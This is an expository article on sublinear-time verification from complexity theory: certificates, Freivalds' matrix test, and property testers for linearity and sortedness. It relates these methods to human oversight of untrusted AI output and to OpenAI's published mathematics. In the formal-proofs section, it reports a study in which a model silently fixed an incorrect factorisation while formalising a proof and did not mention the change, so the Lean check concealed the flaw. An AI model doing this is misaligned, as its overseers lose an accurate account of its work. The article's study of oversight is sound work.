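# How complexity theory verifies long computations in sublinear time, and what human review of AI work could borrow from it

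## What it means to check a computation without redoing it

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a task requires. *A Short History of Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Homer, 2002) dates the field to the early 1960s, when Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns began to measure the time a computation takes as a function of the length of its input. One part of the field studies how someone can check the reported result of a long computation in far less time than the computation took. Rerunning the computation would check the result, but it would take as long as the original. Since the 1980s theorists have developed several much faster methods, and in some of them the checker never looks at most of the computation.

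*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) starts from mathematical proofs too large for one person to check. The proof of the Four Colour Theorem depended on a computer run that finished within two weeks on the machines of the day. The classification of finite simple groups filled about 15,000 pages, by one estimate, and a large team had divided up the lemmas. Babai and colleagues doubted that any one person could check all the parts. They thought it even harder to check a tape that supposedly holds the correct output of a huge computation. Running the computation again is poor evidence that the output is correct, because the second run would repeat any systematic error in the implementation.

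The same problem later arose when people handed computations to strangers. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) mentions projects in which volunteers' home computers scan radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A malicious volunteer could falsely report that a stretch of data contains none. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, by Walfish and Blumberg, reviews the usual remedies and the assumption behind each. Running the job on several machines helps only if they fail independently, and rented machines often share the same hardware and software. Auditing a small sample of the answers helps only if wrong answers are fairly frequent, and trusted hardware helps only if it works correctly. Walfish and Blumberg prefer that each result come with a proof of correctness that is quick to check, so that nobody has to guess in advance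 which faults will occur.

### The prover, the verifier and the write-up

The prover is the party that did the work and wants others to accept the result. The verifier is the party that checks the result with limited time or reading. The prover may be dishonest, and the verifier cannot know beforehand whether it is.

Suppose the prover receives a list of 1,000 six-digit numbers and a recipe a million steps long. Each step adds or multiplies two numbers already on the page and keeps the last six digits of the result. The prover writes one line per step ("line 4,017 = line 12 × line 3,950", followed by the value), and the value on the last line is the answer. The input length n, counted in numbers, is 1,000, and the computation length T, counted in steps, is 1,000,000. The recipe fits on half a page because a short rule fixes which two numbers each step combines. A verifier who had to read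 a million separate instructions would lose the time savings before starting to check, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues impose a condition on their computations.

Theorists usually represent such a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple gates. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), each gate computes the AND or OR of two bits, or the NOT of one. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each line of the example becomes a small cluster of gates, and the circuit need not be much larger than the number of steps. Walfish and Blumberg call a full record of the values on all the wires a transcript, and the million lines are such a record. If the claimed answer is false, it has no valid transcript, so at least one line of whatever the prover writes will not follow from the lines it cites.

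A checking method needs two guarantees. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a correct claim when the prover defends it honestly, either always or with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. In the stricter form that Chen and colleagues write down, for a verifier V:

- Completeness: for every true claim there is an honest prover with which Pr[V accepts] = 1.
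- Soundness: for every false claim and every prover, Pr[V accepts] ≤ δ.

Neither guarantee is useful alone, because a verifier can achieve perfect completeness by accepting everything or perfect soundness by rejecting everything. The probability in both lines comes from the verifier's own coin flips, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an estimate of how often provers err or what their errors look like. Even if δ is as large as 1/2, twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

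A verifier who checks all million lines gets both guarantees without using randomness, but Walfish and Blumberg point out that this takes as much work as doing the computation.

### Sublinear in what?

The work a check takes is sublinear in some quantity if it grows more slowly than that quantity. The word is ambiguous unless we name the quantity, and the literature on fast checking uses it for three claims that are easy to confuse.

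One claim is that the verifier takes far fewer than T steps, though it may still read the whole question, all 1,000 numbers of it. Interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover over several rounds, can achieve this. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier's time is n plus the depth of the circuit, multiplied by a fixed power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. For a shallow circuit the total stays close to n. If every line of the example needed the line just before it, the depth would be about as large as T and the saving would vanish. The logarithmic factor also affects whether checking is worthwhile. If the power were two, the factor would be about 400 for a million steps, and the verifier would take some 400,000 steps to check them, which is too small a saving to be useful. For a trillion steps on the same input, the verifier would take about 1.6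 million, a large saving. Cryptographic arguments also bring the verifier's time close to n, without the restriction on depth, but their soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Certificates, which are strings that accompany an answer and make it quick to check, save time for some problems. However, the verifier has to read the certificate in full, and Walfish and Blumberg note that many computations offer no such shortcut without more advanced theory.

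A different claim is that the verifier reads only part of the proof. With a probabilistically checkable proof, the verifier reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. Reading few bits does not by itself make the verifier fast. The definition in Sudan (2009), *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, allows running time polynomial in n, the length of the statement, which the verifier reads in full. The proof is also longer than the plain transcript, in some constructions astronomically so. Goldwasser and colleagues add that, in practice, the verifier must either hold the entire proof or have some assurance that the prover cannot alter it once the questions begin.

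Another claim is that the verifier reads only part of the input, such as 50 of the 1,000 starting numbers in the example. Property testing makes this possible, but with a necessarily weaker guarantee, because a verifier who skips most of the input will usually miss a change in one number. The verifier therefore only has to reject inputs that are ε-far from having the desired property, meaning that they differ from every object with the property in more than a fraction ε of places.

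Babai and colleagues obtained the second and third savings together, and their total checking time is only a power of the logarithm of the length of the statement and proof. (They note that the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300.) This required the statement to be written in an error-correcting code, a redundant format in which any two different statements differ in many places. Without the code, a prover could supply a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem and the verifier would not detect the difference. Someone still has to read the whole statement once to encode it.

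### Why random lines of an ordinary write-up are not enough

A verifier given the million lines might pick some at random and check only those. Each check requires reading just three lines, the chosen one and the two it cites. Errors in a computation show up locally. Babai and colleagues observed the same about a full computer with memory, where any error in the history of its work appears as a clash between two records.

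Let ε be the fraction of lines that fail to follow from the lines they cite. One random line passes the check with probability 1 − ε. If the verifier picks k lines independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If 1% of the lines are wrong and the verifier checks 300 at random, it misses every error with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so it finds at least one with probability of about 95%. This probability doesn't depend on the length of the write-up, so checking 300 lines works as well for a billion lines as for a million. People who audit stored data rely on the same fact. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that if a storage company has corrupted 1% of a file's blocks, a customer who tests 460 random blocks will detect the corruption with probability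 above 99%, whatever the size of the file.

If only one of the million lines is wrong, ε is 0.000001. When the verifier checks 100 lines, its chance of missing the error is (1 − ε)^k, which is about 1 − kε, or 0.9999, so its chance of finding the error is 0.01%. Even if it never picked the same line twice, it would have to check 950,000 lines to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

A dishonest prover has good reason to arrange the second case. The prover works correctly up to line 400,000, writes 318,205 there instead of the true value, 318,204, and then carries on correctly from that value. Many of the later values are now false, possibly including the answer, but only line 400,000 would fail a check, because every later line follows from the lines it cites. If the final answer still comes out right, the prover can try an error on another line. Sudan notes that in mathematics generally,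 one can build a "proof" of any false assertion with just one subtly hidden error, as in the familiar demonstrations that 1 = 2.

He also states it formally. He rewrites the claim as a long list of small conditions, each on three bits of the proof, and the verifier tests one condition at random. When the claim is false, every purported proof violates at least one condition, so with up to n conditions the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1/n. For some false claims, some purported proofs violate only one condition, and the probability is then no better than about 1/n. Testing k conditions multiplies the probability by roughly k, as long as k is much smaller than n.

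Choosing which lines to check by a rule fixed in advance would be worse, because a prover who knows the rule can put the error in a line that won't be checked. This is why nearly all methods for reading less of a computation depend on random choices that the prover cannot predict.

Even accidental errors can be rare and still do serious damage. Ateniese and colleagues warn that spot checks miss the corruption of a single byte, and that one altered bit can ruin an encrypted file. So any method that leaves most of the work unread has to deal with rare errors in one of three ways. It can have the prover rewrite the work in an encoding where one false step spoils a large share of the places. It can rely on someone to point to the error, such as a rival who gains by exposing it. Or it can tolerate rare errors and aim to catch only widespread ones. A short certificate avoids this problem only because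 the verifier reads all of it.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In the example, every line follows from earlier lines by arithmetic. Much of the work that people want to check isn't like that. Chen and colleagues borrow the case of an AI model that drafts a long legal contract. Whether a passage is correct depends on how a competent person would judge it, and the goal is to avoid having a person read every passage carefully.

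Complexity theorists model such judgements with an oracle, a function that the parties can question but cannot look inside. A computation with an oracle gets each answer in one step and may use it to decide what to do next. In a circuit, the questions go to special oracle gates. In the write-up, they become a new kind of line, such as "the lawyer's answer to the question on line 512: yes". The verifier cannot confirm that line by arithmetic, but it can check it directly by asking the lawyer again, which counts as one query. (Looking at one place in a proof also counts as a query, since the theory treats the proof as something the verifier can consult place by place.) The verifier now has limits on both time and queries, and Chen and colleagues require it to make far fewer queries than the computation made. Their oracle can also represent a large database, such as the web.

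Modeling human judgment as an oracle makes people seem more reliable than they are, because an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer is correct by definition. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that human judges are inconsistent and suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. No protocol that uses human judgment as its oracle corrects a judge who is consistently wrong, because soundness only guarantees that the result agrees with that judge. The oracle also limits the choice of method. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), earlier researchers avoided a known barrier to short checks of computations that use an oracle by assuming either an honest opponent or a computation that can tolerate some wrong answers.

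When an AI system produces more work than a person can reread, the person is like a weak verifier checking a powerful, untrusted prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) frames the problem this way. Which of the assumptions behind these methods could human reviewers plausibly meet?

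## Certificates: answers that come with a quick check

Certificates are the simplest of the fast checking methods, because the verifier reads everything it receives and makes no random choices. They save work when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, someone looking for the factors of 8,051 could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until reaching the twenty-third prime, 83, which works. A prover who has already done this can hand over 83 and 97, and the verifier only has to multiply them.

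The work saved by checking grows quickly with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. Schoolbook multiplication of the two primes takes about a million single-digit multiplications, while trial division would have to test roughly 10^1000 candidates. Faster factoring methods exist, but no published method for ordinary computers comes close to factoring a number that large.

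### What NP guarantees

Theorists call the class of yes-or-no questions with this feature NP, for "nondeterministic polynomial time". A type of question is in NP if there is a verifier V and a fixed polynomial p (such as n² or n³) for which the following holds for every question x of length n:

- If the answer is yes, there is a certificate w, of length at most p(n), for which V accepts the pair (x, w).
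- If the answer is no, V rejects (x, w) for every w.
- V takes at most p(n) steps.

For factoring, the question is whether a number N has a factor between 2 and k, and the certificate is the factor. The first two conditions are completeness and soundness with no chance of error. A false claim has no valid certificate, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot produce one.

The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, since the verifier can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most theorists believe they do, which would mean that some questions whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

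Membership in NP doesn't guarantee a quick check. A verifier that takes n^10 steps satisfies the definition, even though that means 10^30 steps for a question of length 1,000. The certificate, which the verifier reads in full, can also be much longer than the question. And the definition bounds the verifier's work in terms of n, regardless of T, so the million-line write-up counts as a certificate even though checking it saves nothing. A certificate much shorter than T exists only if the problem's structure allows one, and somebody has to find that structure.

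### When the answer is that no such object exists

The definition requires certificates only for "yes" answers. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. For the numbers from 1 to 7,824 such a colouring exists, and its certificate is a list of 7,824 colours, which fits in a kilobyte. No colouring works for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and their software's proof of this took up about 200 terabytes.

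The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. If NP and coNP were equal, every claim of the form "no such object exists" about an NP problem would have a short certificate as well. Most theorists doubt this, but nobody has proved it either way. (A proof that the classes differ would also prove P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make them equal.)

Some problems have short certificates for both yes and no answers. To show that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 50, the prover can again supply the factorization 83 × 97. The verifier multiplies the two numbers, confirms with a fast test that both are prime, and concludes that there is no factor in that range. So a particular negative claim may well have a short certificate, but a reviewer cannot count on it.

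### Checking a program's answers one at a time

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied the idea of checking answers to ordinary software in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Testing a program on sample inputs leaves the other inputs uncovered, and proving a program correct is laborious. They proposed to check each answer when the program gives it. Their checker receives a program P that should compute a function f, together with one input x, and it may run P on further inputs of its choice. It has to satisfy two conditions:

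- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker reports a bug with high probability.

If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to take much less time than computing f, not counting its calls to P. Otherwise a programmer could write a second program for f and compare the answers, and might make the same mistake in both programs.

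In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for checking matrix multiplication. Suppose a program reports that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. The verifier picks a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, each chosen by a coin flip. It computes Br, then A(Br), then Cr, and accepts if A(Br) equals Cr.

If C = AB, then A(Br) and Cr always agree. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of the vector Dr is then D_ij·r_j plus terms that do not involve r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r_j can make this entry zero, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2.

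For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the verifier misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects C. Of the four possible vectors, the two that end in 1 expose the error.

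For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 1,000³, or 10^9, multiplications. One round of the test takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3 × 10^6 multiplications. Twenty rounds take about 6 × 10^7, roughly a seventeenth as many as the schoolbook method, and a wrong answer passes all twenty with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. The test is sublinear in T but not in the size of the input, since the verifier reads all three matrices.

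Freivalds' test also catches rare errors, which checking random lines usually misses. If a single entry of C is wrong, a verifier who recomputes one random entry has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Freivalds' test detects the error half the time, because the random vector r combines the entries of each row into one sum, and the wrong entry changes its row's sum whenever r has a 1 in that entry's column. The prover has to commit to C before the verifier draws r, because a prover who knew r could choose errors that cancel out.

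### Programs that supply their own certificates

Freivalds' test needs only the program's answer. For many other problems the answer alone isn't enough, so the programmer has to change the program to output a certificate too. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed such programs in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011).

Suppose a host wants a program to seat guests at two tables so that no two guests who have quarrelled sit together. If a seating exists, the program prints it, and the host checks it against the list of quarrels. If none exists, there is always a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next, and the program prints that instead. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number, so no seating exists. With three tables, a seating is still a certificate for "yes",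 but nobody knows a short certificate for "no" that works in every case.

Mehlhorn and Näher had seen the need for certificates in their own software library, LEDA. An early version included a program that tested whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines. The program wrongly answered "no" for some networks that could be drawn this way, and it gave users nothing to check. When later versions answered "no", they also identified a part of the network that made such a drawing impossible.

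The designer of a certifying algorithm has to work out what the certificate should be, and has to prove once that a valid certificate implies a correct answer. After that, users no longer have to trust the main program, only the much simpler one that checks the certificate. (Some researchers now train AI models to prove their own answers, usually through interactive proofs.)

### Formal proofs

Formal proofs work the same way in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Finding a proof may take years, but a computer can usually check a fully written one in a modest amount of time. The kernel reads the whole proof and rejects it if even one step is wrong.

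In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results under the title *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its model formalised each argument in what the company called a Lean certificate. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). If the certificates are valid, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can skip most of those pages and focus on the formal statements.

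Someone still has to read those statements, because the kernel cannot check whether they express what the mathematicians meant. If a mistake in a formal definition means that no object satisfies it, any theorem about all such objects is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a proof that used an incorrect factorisation, and asked for the argument in Lean. The model corrected the factorisation without mentioning it and returned a valid proof, so the successful check did not reveal the error in the original argument. This is predictable, because the procedure keeps revising the formal proof until Lean accepts it and never tests whether it still follows the written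 one.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI announced the solution in September 2026. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, its model took about 88 hours to find it and 17 more to formalise and verify it. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The certificate therefore supports the theorem,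 but the paper that people would read to understand it still needs ordinary review.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company posed roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. It also mentions Lean proofs for "many" of the results, without giving a number. According to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a formalisation, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

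For the remaining majority, readers have only the written arguments. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that unformalised results could contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative gave a slightly different figure, saying that about 50% of the results were released without full verification.

The first errors surfaced within a day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on 7 October because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae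 credits outside experts.

Outside mathematicians have since read parts of the collection, and Infobae collected their assessments in late November in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University found some of the texts so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. These readings do not give an error rate. Nor do the three withdrawals out of 722, because no one is reported to have checked every manuscript with equal care.

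The formalised results in the release come with certificates that a computer can recheck at any time, so people need to judge only the statements and their importance. Specialists must read the other results line by line, and a model can now produce such papers much faster than specialists can read them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, Infobae reports.

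### Is checking generally easier than doing?

Many proposals for overseeing AI systems rest on a broader claim, that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, presents this as a principle in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but if another model points out a possible bug, a person can much more easily judge whether it is real. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

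The conjecture that P ≠ NP, often cited in discussions of this claim, supports it less than people tend to assume. Every problem in NP has a quick check by definition. If P ≠ NP, some of those problems are hard to solve, so checking is easier than solving for some problems that were already known to be easy to check. The conjecture implies nothing about tasks for which nobody has defined a certificate, such as choosing a good refrigerator or judging whether a research plan is wise. It also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and ordinary cases may be much easier to solve.

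Even within NP, the gap between solving and checking may be smaller than theorists have assumed. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain NP problems take time exponential in the number of variables. Inc. Russia reports that the company released a Lean version with the proof, and that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. If the disproof holds, P ≠ NP could still be true, because an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still slower than polynomial time.

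For some tasks, checking the work is harder than doing it. Writing a program that halts is easy, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes is also easy, but a person who sees only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Defenders of the general claim answer that a reviewer can ask for the two primes, or for a proof that the program halts, and reject work that comes without such a certificate. This works only when a certificate exists and both sides agree on what counts as one, so it doesn't help with the refrigerator.

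Leike's example of code review involves two kinds of claim. "This line lets an attacker read the password file" is easy to check, because the reviewer can try the attack. "This code has no security holes" means that no successful attack exists, and confirming and fixing many bugs does not prove it. Similarly, a visitor to a website can see that the pages load but not that the site keeps its data safe.

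Defenders reply that delegation rarely requires certainty, and that a reasonable chance of catching a serious flaw is often enough. That seems right for many kinds of work, but less so when a single missed flaw would be disastrous or the author is deliberately hiding it. Much then depends on how often a reviewer would fail to recognise a flaw even after someone pointed it out. Defenders cite the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hid malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Lay readers can quickly follow some of the entries with an explanation. The lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, however, because people would rarely notice a flaw they couldn't recognise. Software is a better place than most to look for counterexamples, since anyone who finds a security hole can prove it by exploiting it.

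## Property testing: reading a small sample of the input

A verifier who receives a certificate still has to read all of it, along with the whole input. That may be impractical when the input is a database with a trillion entries, or when an expert needs an hour to judge each entry. Property testing lets the verifier read only a small, partly random selection of the input, but the guarantee is weaker.

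A property is a set of objects, such as the sorted lists of length n. A property tester may read any entry of an object x, and it has to meet two conditions:

- If x has the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If x is ε-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The tester may give either verdict on an object that lacks the property but isn't ε-far from having it. For example, a list of a million entries with 40 out of place is not sorted, but it isn't 1%-far from sorted either, so a tester with ε = 1% may accept or reject it. For inputs that have the property or are ε-far from it, repeating the test enough times and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of error as small as desired.

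Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan formulated this framework in the 1990s, as did Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, who applied it to graphs in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*. In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) objected to the alternative of asking the verifier to catch every wrong object with some small probability, because such a verifier might pass a very wrong output most of the time.

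The host from the earlier example, who wants to seat guests at two tables with no quarrel at either, can use a graph tester. The host picks a random group of guests, asks about every pair in it, and accepts if the group can sit at two tables without a quarrel. A seating that works for everyone also works for the group, so the host never wrongly rejects. If every seating of the whole party leaves many quarreling pairs sitting together, the group will very probably contain a ring of quarrels that rules out a seating. The size of the group depends on ε but not on the number of guests. The test also works for three tables, with a larger group, and Goldreich and colleagues proved similar results for various ways of dividing up a graph.

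The result depends on measuring the distance ε as a fraction of all possible pairs of guests. If 100,000 guests have each quarrelled with at most five others, there are at most 250,000 quarrels among five billion pairs. Every such list is within 1% of a list with no quarrels, so a tester could accept it without reading it. Measuring distance as a fraction of the actual quarrels avoids this problem, but the number of queries needed then grows like the square root of the number of guests.

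### The linearity test

The best-known tester comes from Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Rubinfeld, who were looking for ways to check programs. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) treats their 1993 paper as the unofficial beginning of property testing. Their test applies to a function f that takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. Strings add place by place with 1 + 1 = 0, so 0110 + 0011 = 0101. The function is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. As *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) explains, this is equivalent to f returning 1 exactly when the number of 1s in some fixed set of places is odd.

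For n = 20, a full table of f has 1,048,576 entries. The tester picks x and y at random, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and rejects unless the first two values add up to the third. It always accepts a linear function. If f is ε-far from every linear function, one trial rejects with probability at least the smaller of ε/2 and 1/6.

For ε = 1%, each trial therefore rejects with probability at least 0.5%, and 600 trials, or 1,800 reads, catch the fault about 95% of the time. A later analysis raised the bound from ε/2 to ε, which halves the number of reads. The test would need the same number of reads for strings of 1,000 bits, whose table has 2^1000 entries.

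By the theorem, a table that is far from linear must contain many contradictory triples, which random checks can catch. In an ordinary write-up, a single false line can make many later values wrong and still escape random checks. To prove the theorem, let δ be the probability that one trial rejects, and suppose that δ is below 1/6. The proof builds a linear function g close to f. For each string x, g(x) is the most common value of f(x + y) + f(y) over all strings y.

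- **The votes nearly all agree.** The votes of two random strings y and z can differ only if f(x + y) + f(x + z) ≠ f(y + z) or f(y) + f(z) ≠ f(y + z). Each of these is a failed trial on two random strings, so the votes differ with probability at most 2δ. It follows that g(x) has at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of the votes, for every x.
- **The function g is linear.** Take any x and y, and pick z at random. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, which is above zero, the following all hold: g(x) = f(x + z) + f(z), g(y) = f(y + z) + f(z), and g(x + y) = f(x + z) + f(y + z). Adding the equations for g(x) and g(y) cancels f(z) and gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). Since z doesn't appear in that equation, one suitable z is enough to prove it.
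- **The functions f and g rarely differ.** If f(x) ≠ g(x), at least half of the votes on x contradict f(x), and each contradiction is a failed trial. So f and g differ on at most a fraction 2δ of the strings.

If f is ε-far from every linear function, it is ε-far from g, so 2δ must be greater than ε. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of the claim that the votes agree, with a slightly looser bound, inside a restricted logical system. The test also works for functions between other finite groups, such as multiplication by a fixed number modulo a million. According to *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019), the number of queries is still proportional to 1/ε. Probabilistically checkable proofs use this test and a related test for low-degree polynomials.

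### Recovering a correct value from a corrupted table

The voting in the proof is also a practical way to read a table that contains errors. Suppose f agrees with some linear function L on 99% of its entries, and the verifier wants L(x) for a particular x. Reading f(x) is risky, because whoever corrupted the table may have changed that entry.

The verifier picks a random string r instead and computes f(x + r) + f(r). Although x is fixed, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any string. Each entry is therefore wrong with probability at most 1%, and both are right with probability at least 98%. When both are right, their sum is L(x + r) + L(r) = L(x). If the verifier does this five times and takes the majority answer, it gets the wrong value with probability below one in 10,000, after ten reads.

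This method, called self-correction, works for every x, including those whose entries are corrupted, and the verifier never has to find out which entries are wrong. It relies on redundancy, since each value of a linear function can be computed from many different pairs of other values. An alphabetical list of names has no such redundancy. If someone replaces the 400,000th name, the rest of the list shows only roughly where the missing name falls in the alphabet.

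### Testing whether a list is sorted

There is a fast way to test whether a list is sorted, but two natural designs fail. One design picks random pairs of neighbouring entries and checks that the left one is smaller. Suppose a list should contain the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 in increasing order, but instead runs from 500,001 to 1,000,000 and then from 1 to 500,000. Sorting it would mean changing half of the entries, yet only one of its 999,999 neighbouring pairs is out of order, so a small sample would probably miss it.

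Comparing the entries at two random positions, however far apart, reveals that that list is unsorted about half the time. But this test usually fails on 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, ..., where again half the entries need changing. Only the 500,000 pairs of swapped neighbours are out of order, among roughly 500 billion pairs, so a random pair has about a one in a million chance of being out of order. Raskhodnikova includes both designs as failed attempts in her lecture slides on sublinear algorithms.

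Ergün and colleagues solved the problem with binary search, the method people use to find a word in a printed dictionary. The tester picks a random position i, reads the value there, and searches for that value as if the list were sorted. It looks at the middle entry, continues in the left or right half depending on whether the value is smaller or larger, and keeps halving. If the search does not lead back to position i, the tester rejects. (This assumes that all the values are different. Otherwise the tester breaks ties by position.)

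In the proof, a position is good if the search for its value finds it. Suppose i < j are two good positions. The searches for their values follow the same path until some entry m separates them. At m, the search for the value at i goes left or stops, so that value is at most m. The search for the value at j goes right or stops, so that value is at least m. The values at good positions are therefore in increasing order. If at most a fraction ε of the positions were bad, changing those entries would sort the list. *Erasure-Resilient Property Testing* (2016) notes that the argument holds for every binary search tree, so the search need not start exactly in the middle.

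If a list is ε-far from sorted, each trial thus rejects with probability at least ε. With ε = 1%, 300 trials find a bad position with probability about 95%. Each search in a list of a million entries takes about 20 reads, since 2^20 is just over a million, so 300 trials take about 6,000 reads, or 0.6% of the list. The two lists that wrongly passed the simpler tests fail at least half of the individual trials.

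A sorting program's output should contain the same items as its input, as well as being in order. A program that ignored its input and always printed 1, 2, 3 and so on would pass a check of order alone. Ergün and colleagues therefore also pick random items from the input and look for them in the output, again by binary search.

### How little can a tester read?

The 20 reads per search are not wasteful, because Ergün and colleagues proved that any tester for sortedness that only compares entries needs at least on the order of log n queries. An entry can be out of order with its neighbour, with an entry a thousand places away, or with one in the other half of the list. A tester that makes far fewer comparisons misses some range of distances, and a list shaped like nested saw teeth can have all its disorder within that range. Eldar Fischer extended the bound to testers that use the values in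 any way, and *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (2018) returns to the problem for testers that choose later queries after seeing earlier answers. A verifier who can't choose positions and only receives random entries needs about √n of them.

For some properties, the verifier has to read most of the input. *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* (Goldreich, 2026) gives the example of a table of n values that should all lie on one polynomial of degree d. Any d + 1 values lie on some such polynomial, just as any two points lie on a line. A verifier that has read only d + 1 values therefore has no grounds to reject the table, so it needs d + 2 queries. When d is half of n, that is more than half of the table.

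No tester can reliably find a single isolated error either. Suppose a string should consist of n zeros but may have a single 1 at an unknown place. If the 1 is there, a verifier that reads q entries finds it with probability q/n on average, and otherwise reads only zeros, as it would in the correct string. To accept the correct string with probability 2/3 and reject every faulty one with probability 2/3, it must read at least n/3 entries. Similarly, if one entry of the million-entry table is wrong, each trial of the linearity test has about a three-in-a-million chance of detecting it.

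Tolerating rare errors can make checking much faster. Suppose someone fills in a 1,000 × 1,000 table for an operation on 1,000 elements and claims that (a·b)·c always equals a·(b·c). Trying every triple takes a billion checks. Sridhar Rajagopalan and Leonard Schulman reduced this to around a million steps and proved that an exact check can't do much better. If no row or column repeats an element, a test by Ergün and colleagues takes roughly 1,000 steps, times logarithmic factors, to check whether the table is close to one with this property.

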